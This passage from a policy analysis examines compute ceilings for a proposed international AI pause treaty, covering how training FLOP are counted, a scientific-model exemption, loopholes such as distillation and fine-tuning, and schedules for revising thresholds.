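Raising the total fivefold, to 10^26 FLOP, would sustain a cluster that could train a frontier-sized model in a year. It would also employ more engineers in one country than published scientific training has recently employed worldwide. The lowest total would cover present demand, since scientists worldwide have published only three models above 10^24 FLOP since mid-2024. Drafters who fear breakout could start with that total and raise it when real projects need more.

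### What counts towards the totals

Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and leaving out discarded experiments. This makes sense for limiting a model's abilities but works badly for limiting standing teams, because experiments use the same chips and engineers as final runs. If projects needed three times the chip time of their final runs, the yearly total in the example, with experiments left out, would in practice support 4,800 chips. If they needed ten times, it would support 16,000. Drafters could leave experiments out of the per-run ceiling but include them in the yearly total.

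Small omissions from training records also matter more in a treaty than in the European law Erben and colleagues had in mind. Their proposal would let developers skip detailed records for steps that together use less than 20% of a model's training computation. Under a ceiling of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, those steps could use almost 10^24 FLOP, about the limit MIRI's draft sets for an entire ordinary run.

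Synthetic data, which other models generate for use in training, is harder to classify. Epoch AI reports that generating it took about 25% of the pre-training computation budget for the language model phi-4. The EU's AI Act mentions synthetic data generation among the activities whose computation counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude this computation if other developers could reuse the data, but would count it if the data depends on the current state of the model in training.

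AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took only about 10^11, or about 1/540 as much. If a chemistry model learned to plan reactions in the same way and inspectors counted only the learning, its developer could stay under 5 × 10^24 FLOP while using about 2.7 × 10^27 in all.

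MIRI's draft would probably count each 32-bit operation as two. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. Double counting therefore makes little sense in a limit on ability, but it is reasonable in a limit on chip use, because 32-bit operations take longer. Drafters could count all operations equally toward the ceiling per run and measure the yearly total in chip time.

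Inspectors also have to choose between estimates based on the model and on the hardware. For 23 models that Erben and colleagues checked, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. For Evo 2, the parameter rule gives 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, and 90 days of chip time at 40% utilisation gives 6.3 × 10^24. Only the second figure exceeds the ceiling in the example. The geometric mean is:

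√(2.25 × 10^24 × 6.3 × 10^24) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2 would pass, but for AlphaFold 2, where the parameter rule is badly wrong, the geometric mean would still be about 40 times too low. A treaty that covers science should rely on chip records and measured utilisation instead. Erben and colleagues also prefer hardware records for regulation in general.

No rule for counting computation can keep a FLOP ceiling tied to a fixed level of ability, because training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability in language models kept falling threefold a year, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP two years from now could match one that takes 4.5 × 10^25 today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Better methods for training language models don't give a weather model general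 abilities, so this is mainly a danger if a developer gets a general model exempted.

The exemption should not apply to further training of general models, even on scientific data, because a relatively small amount of added training can improve them substantially. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which probably had the same starting point and then received training in reasoning. The added training probably took less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training, yet the score on a test of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1-high could think for longer. MIRI's draft limits further training of old models to 10^23 FLOP, and a scientific ceiling of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would allow 50 times as much.

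A developer could also train a new model to imitate an old one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated, with about 3% of the original training computation. Drafters could forbid exempt projects from training on the output of general models, but some scientists would then lose a useful way to label and describe their data.

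### Revising the ceilings

Finke proposes relaxing a pause by raising the compute limit in steps, each after the parties agree that a condition has been met. Finke compares seven approaches to deciding when to raise the limit by how accurately they track risk, how easily the parties can verify them, how much national sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. A fixed date is easy to verify but tracks risk poorly. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks risk best but is harder to verify. None of the eight treaty regimes Finke reviews sets out conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose.

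Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country with a large exempt scientific programme would be best prepared if the agreement ended suddenly, so it might gain by blocking agreement on the conditions. Drafters could reduce that advantage by having the exemption expire a year before the pause ends.

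Before the scientific ceiling is raised, scientists should also have to show that a larger model would do something useful that smaller ones cannot, and inspectors should find no worrying general abilities in models at the existing ceiling. MIRI's draft already lets its agency test declared models to see whether the thresholds need to change. If a test found such abilities, the agency could lower the ceiling at once and leave governments to review the decision afterwards. Raising the ceiling can wait for a full review, because delaying a genome model does much less harm than allowing a general model that the treaty is meant to forbid.

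The draft schedules review conferences every three years, although the agency can change thresholds in between. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, with published forecasts so that developers can plan runs that take two to six months. They also consider tying thresholds to the largest frontier runs, but during a pause there would be no new frontier runs. Drafters have to write the duty to review into the text. Weil and colleagues note that the final draft of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, provided for no updates except for inflation.

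Limiting models by ability could avoid some of these revisions, because the limit would not have to change whenever training became more efficient. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Loss is even less useful for an exemption, because nobody can compare one model's errors on DNA with another's on English.

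### Doing without an exemption

The parties could instead raise the general cap to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so that nobody had to decide which models count as science. But language models would then fit under the cap too. Scher and colleagues put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open model from 2025, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and companies could now train a better one with the same computation. If training efficiency triples each year, raising the cap fivefold uses up about a year and a half of the safety margin.

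A higher cap would also keep frontier engineers working on language models, which would preserve more of the relevant skills than working on genomics models would. Drafters who fear breakout should therefore prefer a narrow exemption, unless inspectors would be too weak to enforce its scope. Drafters planning for a restart after the pause might accept a higher cap to preserve those skills, but it would allow new general models throughout the pause.

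The simplest choice is to keep the cap at 10^24 FLOP with no exemption, which for now would affect only a few genome and protein models. A treaty could also set out an exemption procedure under which no run is exempt until a laboratory proposes one worth the risk, so no government would have a standing allowance to use up.

IFP's plan to redirect companies' chips and staff would apply only to automated AI research that carries severe risks. Protein models would therefore need no exemption, and IFP cites AlphaFold as an example of the applications companies could build instead.

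This fits IFP's criteria for good policy, which include targeting only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm and not creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused. A treaty with inspectors in laboratories and registers of engineers is more likely to be misused. But IFP does not set the thresholds, and its proposal would barely lengthen breakout time. The engineers and chips would stay inside frontier companies, which can reassign them within days, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra's training.

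IFP accepts this because it isn't trying to halt AI. It expects paced research could still advance much faster than research does today. Its incentives would be more useful to science alongside a cap, because most scientific models are small enough to need money and staff more than permission.
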